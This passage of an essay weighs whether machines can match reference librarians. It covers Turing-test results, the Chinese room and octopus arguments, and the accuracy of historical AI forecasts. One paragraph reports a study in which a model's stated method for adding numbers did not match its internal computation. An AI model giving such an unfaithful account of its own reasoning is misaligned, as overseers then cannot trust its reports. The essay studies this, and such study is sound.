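Turing's game has a clearer result. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran the best-known recent versions. In the first, published in 2024, each of 500 people chatted for five minutes with either a person or a machine, then judged which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be a person 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

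Turing's interrogator questioned two players and had to choose between them, so Jones and Bergen's 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, is a closer match. Students and people recruited online chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, again for five minutes. The interrogators picked these machines as the human:

| Machine | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who uses slang | 73% |
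| Llama 3.1, with the same instructions | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without that character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without that character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without that character | 21% |

Turing required only 30 percent, so GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 met his 1950 condition even without playing a character. If 2025 is taken as the date, his forecast was about 25 years too early. GPT-4 might have passed the two-player game in 2023 or 2024 if anyone had tried it with the right instructions. The game also has little to do with library work. GPT-4.5 gained 37 points by playing a shy character who used slang, which would not help it find a source.

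### What libraries use AI for

Library chatbots mostly handle routine questions, especially when the library is closed. ScottAI logged 1,414 sessions in its first year, or about four a day. *User Perspectives on LINK* (DrWeb's Domain, 2026) reports that users of a similar chatbot at the University of South Florida valued its constant availability but disliked its lack of access to the library's licensed databases. This lack of access limits what a chatbot can find, however well it understands the question.

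*From Learning Tool to Teaching Partner* describes how librarians also use chatbots for questions outside their expertise. The librarians in Whitlatch's study had good subject knowledge in only about half of their transactions, so chatbots could improve the human service too.

Staff still handle specialised research and difficult interviews, and they have some new work. At Carnegie Mellon, they choose which sources ScottAI may search, write its instructions and test it by trying to make it fail. Their tests have also revealed outdated pages on the library's website. *Thinking Ethically in the Age of AI* (Duke University Libraries Magazine, 2026) includes an interview with Duke's librarian for "Artificial Intelligence Learning" about teaching students and staff to use AI responsibly.

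Much of the other new work is checking. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, conclude that AI is shifting librarians towards verifying its output and correcting plausible mistakes. They based this on only 19 Reddit comments from library workers, but Marcyk's experience in Michigan fits their conclusion.

### When each event arrived

A forecast of a machine librarian could refer to finding documents, answering questions or understanding the asker, and these have very different dates:

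| Event | Arrival | Reason for the early date | Reason for the late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | 1973 to 1998 | Lexis let trained users search the full text of court decisions | Google's launch helped make searching the web easy for anyone |
| Answering questions | 2023 to 2026 | Companies combined chatbots with web search, so answers came with sources | The best chatbots passed 90 percent on questions about the day's news |
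| Understanding the asker | 2026 to 2030 | The best current systems might already match librarians in writing | Weaknesses in citing, premises and interviewing may take a few more years to fix |

The year 2011 is too early a date for machines matching reference librarians at answering questions, because Watson gave short answers without sources and was not open to the public. Late 2022 is also slightly too early, because the first ChatGPT could not look anything up. 2023 or 2024 is a better date if the standard is the accuracy of human librarians, though someone who wants citations that reliably support the answer could reasonably argue that even 2026 is too early.

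The range for understanding the asker forecasts when a machine will do at least as well as trained librarians in a blind comparison. The comparison would use a representative sample of questions asked by chat or email, allow follow-up questions, and give machine and librarians the same access to databases. The tests on real library questions used models from 2023 and 2024, which were clearly not good enough. Current models are much better, and the librarians they must match also guess, omit sources and miss needs the asker hasn't stated. The best system seems roughly as likely as not to pass such a test in December 2026.

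The chance of a pass by the end of 2030 seems to be about 90 percent. Systems differ greatly in how often they guess and how often they miss false premises, which suggests that developers can reduce both faults. Access to licensed databases depends more on contracts than on research. The main reason for doubt is that few people have measured how well machines conduct reference interviews.

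## Whether answering well shows understanding

A machine that matched trained librarians in a blind comparison would meet the librarian standard, however it produced its answers. But some forecasters predicted that machines would also understand language. Silverstein expected a computer to match a librarian once it could understand language, and Lenat planned for Cyc to understand an encyclopedia. The machine Silverstein described will probably arrive between 2026 and 2030 if answering well is enough for understanding. If understanding takes something more, his forecast would remain unsettled, perhaps permanently, even if a machine could answer every question at the reference desk.

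### The behavioural position

Turing's game judges a machine only by its replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wanted a test that was blind to what the player was made of, because people's intuitions about machines might be biased. Gordon and Helmer took the same approach when they told the RAND panel to interpret "comprehends" behaviouristically.

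The main argument that answering well shows understanding is that people can judge each other's understanding only by what they say and do. A librarian decides on this evidence that a colleague understands English. Anyone who accepts the evidence for a colleague but rejects it for a machine needs a reason for treating them differently.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a machine as understanding a subject if it can answer the questions within a stated scope. Most scopes contain too many questions to ask them all, so a tester can't be certain that the machine understands. Explanations help because one explanation can answer many questions that the tester didn't ask. For example, a machine that says 1900 was not a leap year might have memorised that fact. If it adds that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400, it has also given the right answers for 1800,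 2000 and 2100.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known objection came from John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The programs could infer, without being told, that he didn't eat the hamburger. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

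Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese, and with English rules for matching the characters by shape. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. His argument has two premises:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then whatever runs a program for Chinese understands Chinese.
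2. Searle could run that program without understanding any Chinese.

It follows that running the right program is not enough.

Critics of the second premise reply that Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program. The system also includes the rules and his notes, and it could understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

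Another weakness of the first premise is that it assumes any understanding must belong to whatever runs the program. A games console can run one character who speaks Chinese and another who doesn't, and the console is neither of them. Suppose someone passes Searle a note asking in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer won't describe Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands the question, it is the Chinese speaker whom the program creates, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no one understands it, even if he has memorised the rules. This seems the best reply to the argument, though it shows only that Searle has not ruled out such a mind.

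In 1984 Searle gave a broader version with three premises, from which he concluded that programs by themselves are not enough for minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records serious replies to this version too:

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Programs are purely formal. | A running computer is a physical machine with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers compares a program to a recipe, which is also formal and is not crumbly, although following it can produce a crumbly cake. |
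| Human minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. | The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats such contents as a useful way to predict behaviour, and it can work for machines as well. |
| Formal operations are not enough to produce contents. | Symbols may get their content from causal links to each other and to the world, so a robot with cameras and arms might learn what "hamburger" refers to. |

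Searle replied that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. He could process them without knowing that they came from a camera.

Searle assumed that the machine answers perfectly, unlike Taube, who wrongly concluded that computers could not translate. Searle's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a reference desk, and success there could not refute it. Schank later became more sceptical, and by 2015 he held that no computer understands what people tell it and that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

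Asking a machine whether it understands doesn't settle the question. In 2024 ChatGPT said yes when asked whether it understood English words, and also said yes when asked whether Searle's argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding applied to it.

### The octopus argument

Searle's argument covers every computer program. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower case about programs that learn only from text. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

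The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often responded that way to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A assumes the sender means something by it. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

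The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention.
2. A language model learns only from form, such as the marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

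The first premise is a definition, and not everyone accepts it. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all, and notes that the argument alone predicts nothing about tasks done entirely in language. Answering an emailed library question is usually such a task. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form.

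Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail any sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear problem, its suggestions included taking one stick and punching the bear. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", which they argued was beyond any pure language model. They were wrong about sums, because GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers the same year.

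The second premise no longer describes the leading models. Cheng and Cotterell (2026) note in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* that developers now also train these models on people's judgments of the models' replies, which carry some information about whether communication succeeded. Many models train on images too. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from such data, so their argument, even if sound, doesn't settle whether the chatbots of 2026 understand anything.

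Bender and Koller thought that a model given a large amount of English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", because nothing connected the words to the photographs. But patterns of similarity among the words and among the photographs might connect them. Suppose a program that has learned only from text places "cat" 1 unit from "dog" and 4 from "car", and "dog" 5 from "car". A second program, which has learned only from photographs, sorts them into groups X, Y and Z, with X 1 unit from Y and 4 from Z, and Y 5 from Z. The only matching that fits these distances is X as cats, Y as dogs and Z as cars.

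*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that separately trained systems develop similar structures, and counts it against the octopus argument. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that such correspondences appeal to Bender and Koller's critics because they might allow a model to represent the world without direct contact with it. The evidence seems to weaken the photograph example more than the octopus story. The octopus has no photographs to match, and Bender and Koller regard similarity between words as only a weak reflection of meaning.

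### What researchers believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in language technology in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals since 2019. These 327 were about 5 percent of everyone who qualified.

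Of the respondents who took a side, 51 percent agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67 percent for a model that also had images or other data. Respondents could agree while thinking that no existing model understood anything, because the question was about what some model could do. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should.

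Only 36 percent agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure understanding. At least about 15 percent must therefore have believed that a text-trained model could understand language but that no written test could measure how well. They would not accept a model's writing better answers than librarians as proof that it understands.

The even split may partly reflect who responded. In the United States, 61 percent agreed with the statement about text-trained models, compared with 31 percent in Europe, and Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. Men (58 percent) also agreed more often than women (37 percent). A more representative sample might well have produced a majority against.

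A newer survey suggests that opinion has shifted. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. The respondents were researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29 percent called current systems intelligent, but only about a third selected understanding as something the systems lacked. Højer and colleagues contrast the second figure with the even split of 2022.

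The comparison is weak because leaving a box unticked is not the same as agreeing that a machine understands. For example, 47 percent of respondents did not tick another option, "embodiment", defined as being situated in a physical environment, although a chatbot has no body. Many people seem to have ticked few boxes.

### How much of a speaker's meaning the words contain

Two mathematical results support part of the octopus argument. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) proved that in some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out whether two expressions mean the same thing. Cheng and Cotterell calculated how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. They divide the uncertainty into two parts:

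*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

Here *M* is the meaning, *U* the words and *C* the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the context is also known, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes.

For example, Mandarin speakers can leave out the pronoun in "Do you have chewing gum?" If the remaining words are equally likely to mean "you" or "they", the uncertainty is one bit, the same as in a coin toss. When the situation makes the answer obvious, the first term is zero and the second is one bit. Someone who sees only the words will guess right half the time, however clever they are.

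Cheng and Cotterell tested how well language models could identify pronouns in about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left the pronoun out. They estimated that nobody could identify more than about 93 percent of the pronouns from the isolated lines. A simple rule, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", scored 85 percent. Six language models did hardly any better, including three that had also been trained on images. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so leading models might get closer to the limit.

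Cheng and Cotterell's calculation is good evidence that words often leave out part of what a speaker means, but this limits people as well as machines. A librarian who reads only "Is there a place called P?" can't deduce that the inquirer has rats in the grain, and has to ask. The calculation leaves out such follow-up questions, so it supports testing machines on the reference interview more than the claim that they cannot understand.

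### Evidence from inside the models and from changed questions

Researchers can also look for signs of understanding inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

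People who think models understand something can take this as evidence that the model combined two facts instead of repeating a memorised phrase. It is stronger evidence than being able to read "Texas" off the model's activity, because the experiment shows that the model uses the information. A follower of Searle can still reply that swapping one formal state for another has nothing to do with meaning.

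The same study gives a reason to distrust a model's explanations of how it reached an answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models they tested defined concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time but often failed to apply them. One model correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A person who can state a rule can usually follow it, so testers normally infer one ability from the other. That inference is less safe for machines, which weakens the argument from explanations in *Understanding Understanding*.

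Changing a question can reveal similar gaps. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues altered school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the small ones still count, but some models subtracted five and answered 185. Adding irrelevant details like this lowered scores by up to 65 percent, and changing only the numbers also lowered them.

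Sceptics take such failures to show that models match patterns in wording without grasping what the words describe. A defender can reply that people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. The kiwi test also used models from 2024, and newer ones are much better at mathematics. But in February 2026, chatbots still accepted altered facts in Suzgun and colleagues' news questions.

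A blind test on real library questions would count such mistakes against the machine whichever side is right about understanding.

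## How accurate the forecasts were

In 1954 Dostert expected machine translation within five years, and in 2004 Silverstein expected a machine librarian in 200 to 300 years. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and in 2024 chatbots with web search were arguably as accurate as librarians. If those events fulfilled the two forecasts, Dostert's was 57 years too early and Silverstein's at least 180 years too late. But Silverstein was looking at least forty times further ahead, and a 57-year error is much worse in a five-year forecast than in a 200-year one.

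### Measuring early and late errors on one scale

Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait makes short and long forecasts comparable. A perfect forecast has a ratio of 1. Dostert expected translation to take 5 years and it took 62, a ratio of 12.4. Silverstein predicted a wait of 200 years and the actual wait was 20, a ratio of 0.1.

These ratios are still awkward to compare. A forecast that is too early can give any number above 1, while every forecast that is too late falls between 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm to base 2 puts both on one scale:

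error = log<sub>2</sub>(actual wait / forecast horizon)

An error of +1 means the event took twice as long as forecast, −1 means half as long, and 0 means it happened when forecast. Dostert's error was +3.6 and Silverstein's was −3.3, so Dostert was slightly further off.

The formula doesn't work for a forecast of "never". Bar-Hillel predicted that machines would never translate as well as a person, so his horizon was infinite, which makes his ratio zero and his error minus infinity. That seems too harsh, since an official deciding in 1960 what to expect by 1970 would have done much better to listen to Bar-Hillel than to Dostert. The formula also doesn't account for how confident a forecaster was.

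### Twelve forecasts compared

When a forecaster gave a range, the horizon in this table is the end closer to what happened. Most rows have two arrival dates because people can reasonably disagree about when the event occurred.

| Forecast | Horizon (years) | Assumed arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: success in his game | 50 | 2023 or 2025 | 0.5 or 0.6 |
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 5 | 1963 or 2016 | 0.8 or 3.6 |
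| RAND panel, 1964: automated legal look-up | 10 | 1973 | −0.2 |
| RAND panel, 1964: grammatical translation | 15 | 2006 or 2016 | 1.5 or 1.8 |
| Simon, 1965: any work a person can do | 20 | 2026 or 2030 | 1.6 or 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 30 | 2026 or 2030 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Hendrix, 1980: language systems in widespread use | 10 | 2011 or 2022 | 1.6 or 2.1 |
| Feldman, 2000: systems that find answers and question the user | 5 | 2023 or 2026 | 2.2 or 2.4 |
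| Silverstein, 2004: a machine librarian | 200 | 2024 or 2030 | −3.3 or −2.9 |
| Gartner, 2011: mainstream question answering | 10 | 2023 | 0.3 |
| Survey, 2016: open-ended factual questions | 10 | 2022 or 2026 | −0.7 or 0.0 |
| Survey, 2022: the same | 5 | 2022 or 2026 | −4.3 or −0.3 |

The dates for Simon and Minsky assume that a machine only has to do a librarian's work in writing. Both predicted much more than that, so their true errors are larger. Muehlhauser dates Simon's prediction to 1960, which would add another 0.1 to his error. Hendrix's early date is the year Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones.

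Eight of the twelve forecasts were too early whichever arrival date is used. Ignoring direction, the typical error is about 1.3, or a factor of about two and a half. Averaging the errors with their signs would hide this. With the earlier arrival dates, that average is only 0.1, because the errors of Silverstein and the 2022 survey cancel out most of the others.

The choice of arrival date greatly affects Dostert's error but has much less effect on Silverstein's. If the Georgetown system installed in Italy in 1963 counts as the arrival, translation took less than twice as long as Dostert expected. Even if a machine librarian did not arrive until 2054, Silverstein's error would still be −2.

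Short-term forecasts are the most fragile. The 2022 survey has the largest error in the table if ChatGPT is counted as meeting the milestone, which is a generous reading. But the panel's forecast was off by less than five years, which would matter little to most people planning a library.

These twelve forecasts are the famous or well-documented ones, so the typical error might be quite different in a larger collection.

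### What larger collections contain

The best-known collection of forecasts covers human-level AI in general, not language. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave some sort of date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50 percent chance of arriving, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer in a survey of experts. When a forecast covered only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged.

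Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The predicted time until human-level AI had almost the same distribution in both groups, and in the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the forecasts, and concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

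They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so forecasters don't generally seem to do this.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a flaw in the argument from failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these six failures had a 10-year horizon, compared with a third of all nine forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter horizons than the whole collection, even if forecasters never change their habits. If the failures in the real collection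 have horizons similar to those of the other forecasts, later forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones.

A direct comparison is more informative. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 had very similar waits. The six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. But six public statements are a small sample, and Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists contradicts them. AI Impacts counts its median as 50 years, the third longest among eleven surveys. (Michie offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true median may have been lower.)

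AI Impacts points out that always forecasting "about 30 years" doesn't prove that people are ignoring what happens in the meantime. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year should expect a median wait of 23 years. If AI hasn't arrived 20 years later and the yearly chance still seems to be 3 percent, the median wait is again 23 years. This justifies an unchanged forecast only if the forecaster has learned nothing about the yearly chance from two decades of research, which is hard to believe of an expert.

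Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute with ties to the futurists. Muehlhauser thought that people with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

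This is a good reason not to read much into the cluster at 16 to 25 years, though the three groups are less uniform than they sound. Kruel's interviewees included a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist. He approached them with much the same questions, so his interviews are more like a survey than a set of volunteered opinions. That is an advantage because, as a reader commented under Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions*, people who expect AI soon are more likely to think their forecast worth publishing.

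According to the post, the collection also has no forecasts from before the 1990s with a horizon of more than 50 years, partly because early sceptics called AI impossible and gave no date. A collection of dated forecasts therefore leaves out Taube, just as the error formula leaves out Bar-Hillel.

The clustering of forecasts at 16 to 25 years ahead doesn't show that they are wrong. Those made in 2012 put human-level AI between 2028 and 2037, which could still turn out to be about right.

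### Why so many forecasts missed

Success in a small domain misled many of the early forecasters. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 brought machines no closer to answering questions at a reference desk. But some small successes do lead to broader abilities. In 2020 GPT-2's advice about fighting a bear was ridiculous, but much larger models built in the same way could soon answer such questions sensibly. Nobody could have known from the demonstrations alone that GPT-2's approach would lead to this improvement and SHRDLU's would not.

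More fundamentally, forecasters did not know which parts were missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind (hard work and money) from insight (ideas that nobody has had yet). People can estimate grind tolerably well. The RAND panel was nearly right about legal look-up, which was mostly grind, but predicted translation far too early because it turned out to need new ideas.

In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. The midpoint of that range on a ratio scale is 50 years, which is ten times five and a tenth of 500, and it gives a date of 2027. McCarthy was no doubt lucky, and nobody could have planned anything with a range that wide, but it reflected what people knew more accurately than Silverstein's 200 to 300 years.

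In 2022, forecasters still expected slower progress than occurred. The main methods were already public and most of the remaining work was laborious and routine, so undiscovered ideas can't explain their errors.

The 1960s look more optimistic than they were, partly because people repeated the optimistic remarks. Most early AI papers didn't forecast any dates. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, to be more hopeful about computers. Minsky offered to bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Hardly anyone quotes his answer, and it gives no date that a collection of forecasts could record.

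Surveys can show whether famous quotations exaggerate how wrong the field was, because the organisers report everybody's answer. If Michie's median was 50 years and human-level AI arrives in 2030, the error will be only 0.2, which suggests that the quotations do exaggerate. But the RAND panel's median for translation, also from a survey, was too early by a factor of about three.

Failure then made researchers cautious. Muehlhauser reports that the search for forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Silverstein cited the broken promises of the 1960s as a reason for his pessimism. Overcorrection seems a good explanation of his forecast and the long silence before it, but not of the period as a whole, because Hendrix in 1980 and Feldman in 2000 still made forecasts that were much too early.

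Most of the errors arose because people extrapolated from the methods they could see. Dostert saw rules work on sixty sentences and expected more rules to work on more sentences. Silverstein saw that keyword search was making no progress towards understanding and expected that to continue. Claude Shannon described this mistake in 1963, writing that forecasters predict faster trains and overlook the possibility of aeroplanes. He thought it usually made forecasts too conservative, but it made language forecasts too early while people believed in the current method and too late once they had stopped believing in it.

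This explanation is almost too flexible, because it can account for an error in either direction after the fact. To use it in advance, a forecaster would have to know whether the current method will be enough, which is usually what is in dispute.

### Whether to discount present forecasts

The first argument for discounting these forecasts is that feedback comes too slowly. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts perform well and found that quick feedback is among the most important conditions. A librarian often learns within minutes whether a source was useful, while someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to check the forecast and may never make another like it. On this view, the record gives no reason to trust today's experts more than those of 1965.

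A recent example supports the sceptics. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI taking over its own research in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that continues, everything will take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario, an error of 0.6, roughly the same as Turing's. The 65 percent figure depends on how the results are combined. The median of the individual predictions is 84 percent, which gives an error of about 0.3.

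One reason not to discount long-range forecasts is that they are often right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project that scored predictions, mostly made at least 30 years ahead, by three science fiction writers. Isaac Asimov got 44 percent right, Arthur C. Clarke 47 percent and Robert Heinlein 32 percent, excluding ambiguous cases. These predictions were casual remarks in essays and interviews, and Karnofsky argues that modern AI forecasts, which involve far more work, deserve at least as much attention.

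Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) discusses a more professional effort, a 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident forecasters can still be informative, because someone who is right about 45 percent of their bold predictions knows something, even if they claimed to be almost certain.

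Hit rates like these are hard to interpret because forecasters choose how bold to be. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, or 48 percent. Asimov had a similar hit rate looking 50 years ahead, probably because people who want to say something interesting pick events that could go either way, not because he could see 50 years ahead as well as specialists can see one. Choosing harder predictions can lower the rate sharply, as it did for Heinlein, who got only one of his 17 hard predictions right.

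A stronger argument against discounting is that recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI. Both experts and superforecasters did so in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The same people were too optimistic about other technology, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed only 0.01 million. The forecasters were therefore not cautious about all technology, and no single correction would have fixed both errors.

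The tournament results also give sceptics some support. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on short-range questions did not correlate with forecasters' views of the long-range risks, so nobody can yet use it to decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

Over a single year, people who follow AI closely have done quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, about half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the best scores by the end of 2025:

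| Test | Score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory than about test scores. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Test scores had a clear trend to extend, whereas anyone forecasting in 1965 or 2004 when machines would match a reference librarian had no comparable trend.

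A recent forecast about mathematics was further off than any language forecast in the table. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. In late November 2025, the median forecast of 21 Metaculus users was that it would be settled in December 2059. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude on 20 November 2026. The wait was one year instead of the predicted 34, an error of −5.1.

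This was a small group answering a question that few people had studied. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also cautions that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A reference interview has no proof checker to confirm that the machine has succeeded. But the episode shows that forecasters can still predict dates that are much too late, even after seeing a year of rapid progress.

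The exact wording of a question can decide who was right. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous math problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Experts gave this a 20.4 percent chance of happening by 2030. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2 percent for 2027 because the body that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, which is the event most people had in mind, but Mayland will probably still be right about 2027 because of the waiting period.

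In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast when an AI system would outperform all but the best tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A machine could match reference librarians long before this, because the forecast covers every desk-based occupation and sets a higher standard.

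The panel also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

Multiplying every predicted wait by a fixed number seems unjustified. Tripling the waits, as the forecasts of the 1960s might have suggested, would have made the forecasts of 2022 even worse. Widening the range in both directions is easier to defend. The median expert's date of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. About half of the forecasts in the table of twelve missed by more than a factor of two and a half, so a range with an even chance of containing the true date would run from about 10 to 60 years after 2026, or 2036 to 2086.

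That range is wider than the experts' own range of 2039 to 2065, mostly at the late end. Twelve hand-picked forecasts aren't enough to establish how wide the range should be, and the recent run of forecasts that were too late is a reason to put more weight on its early half.
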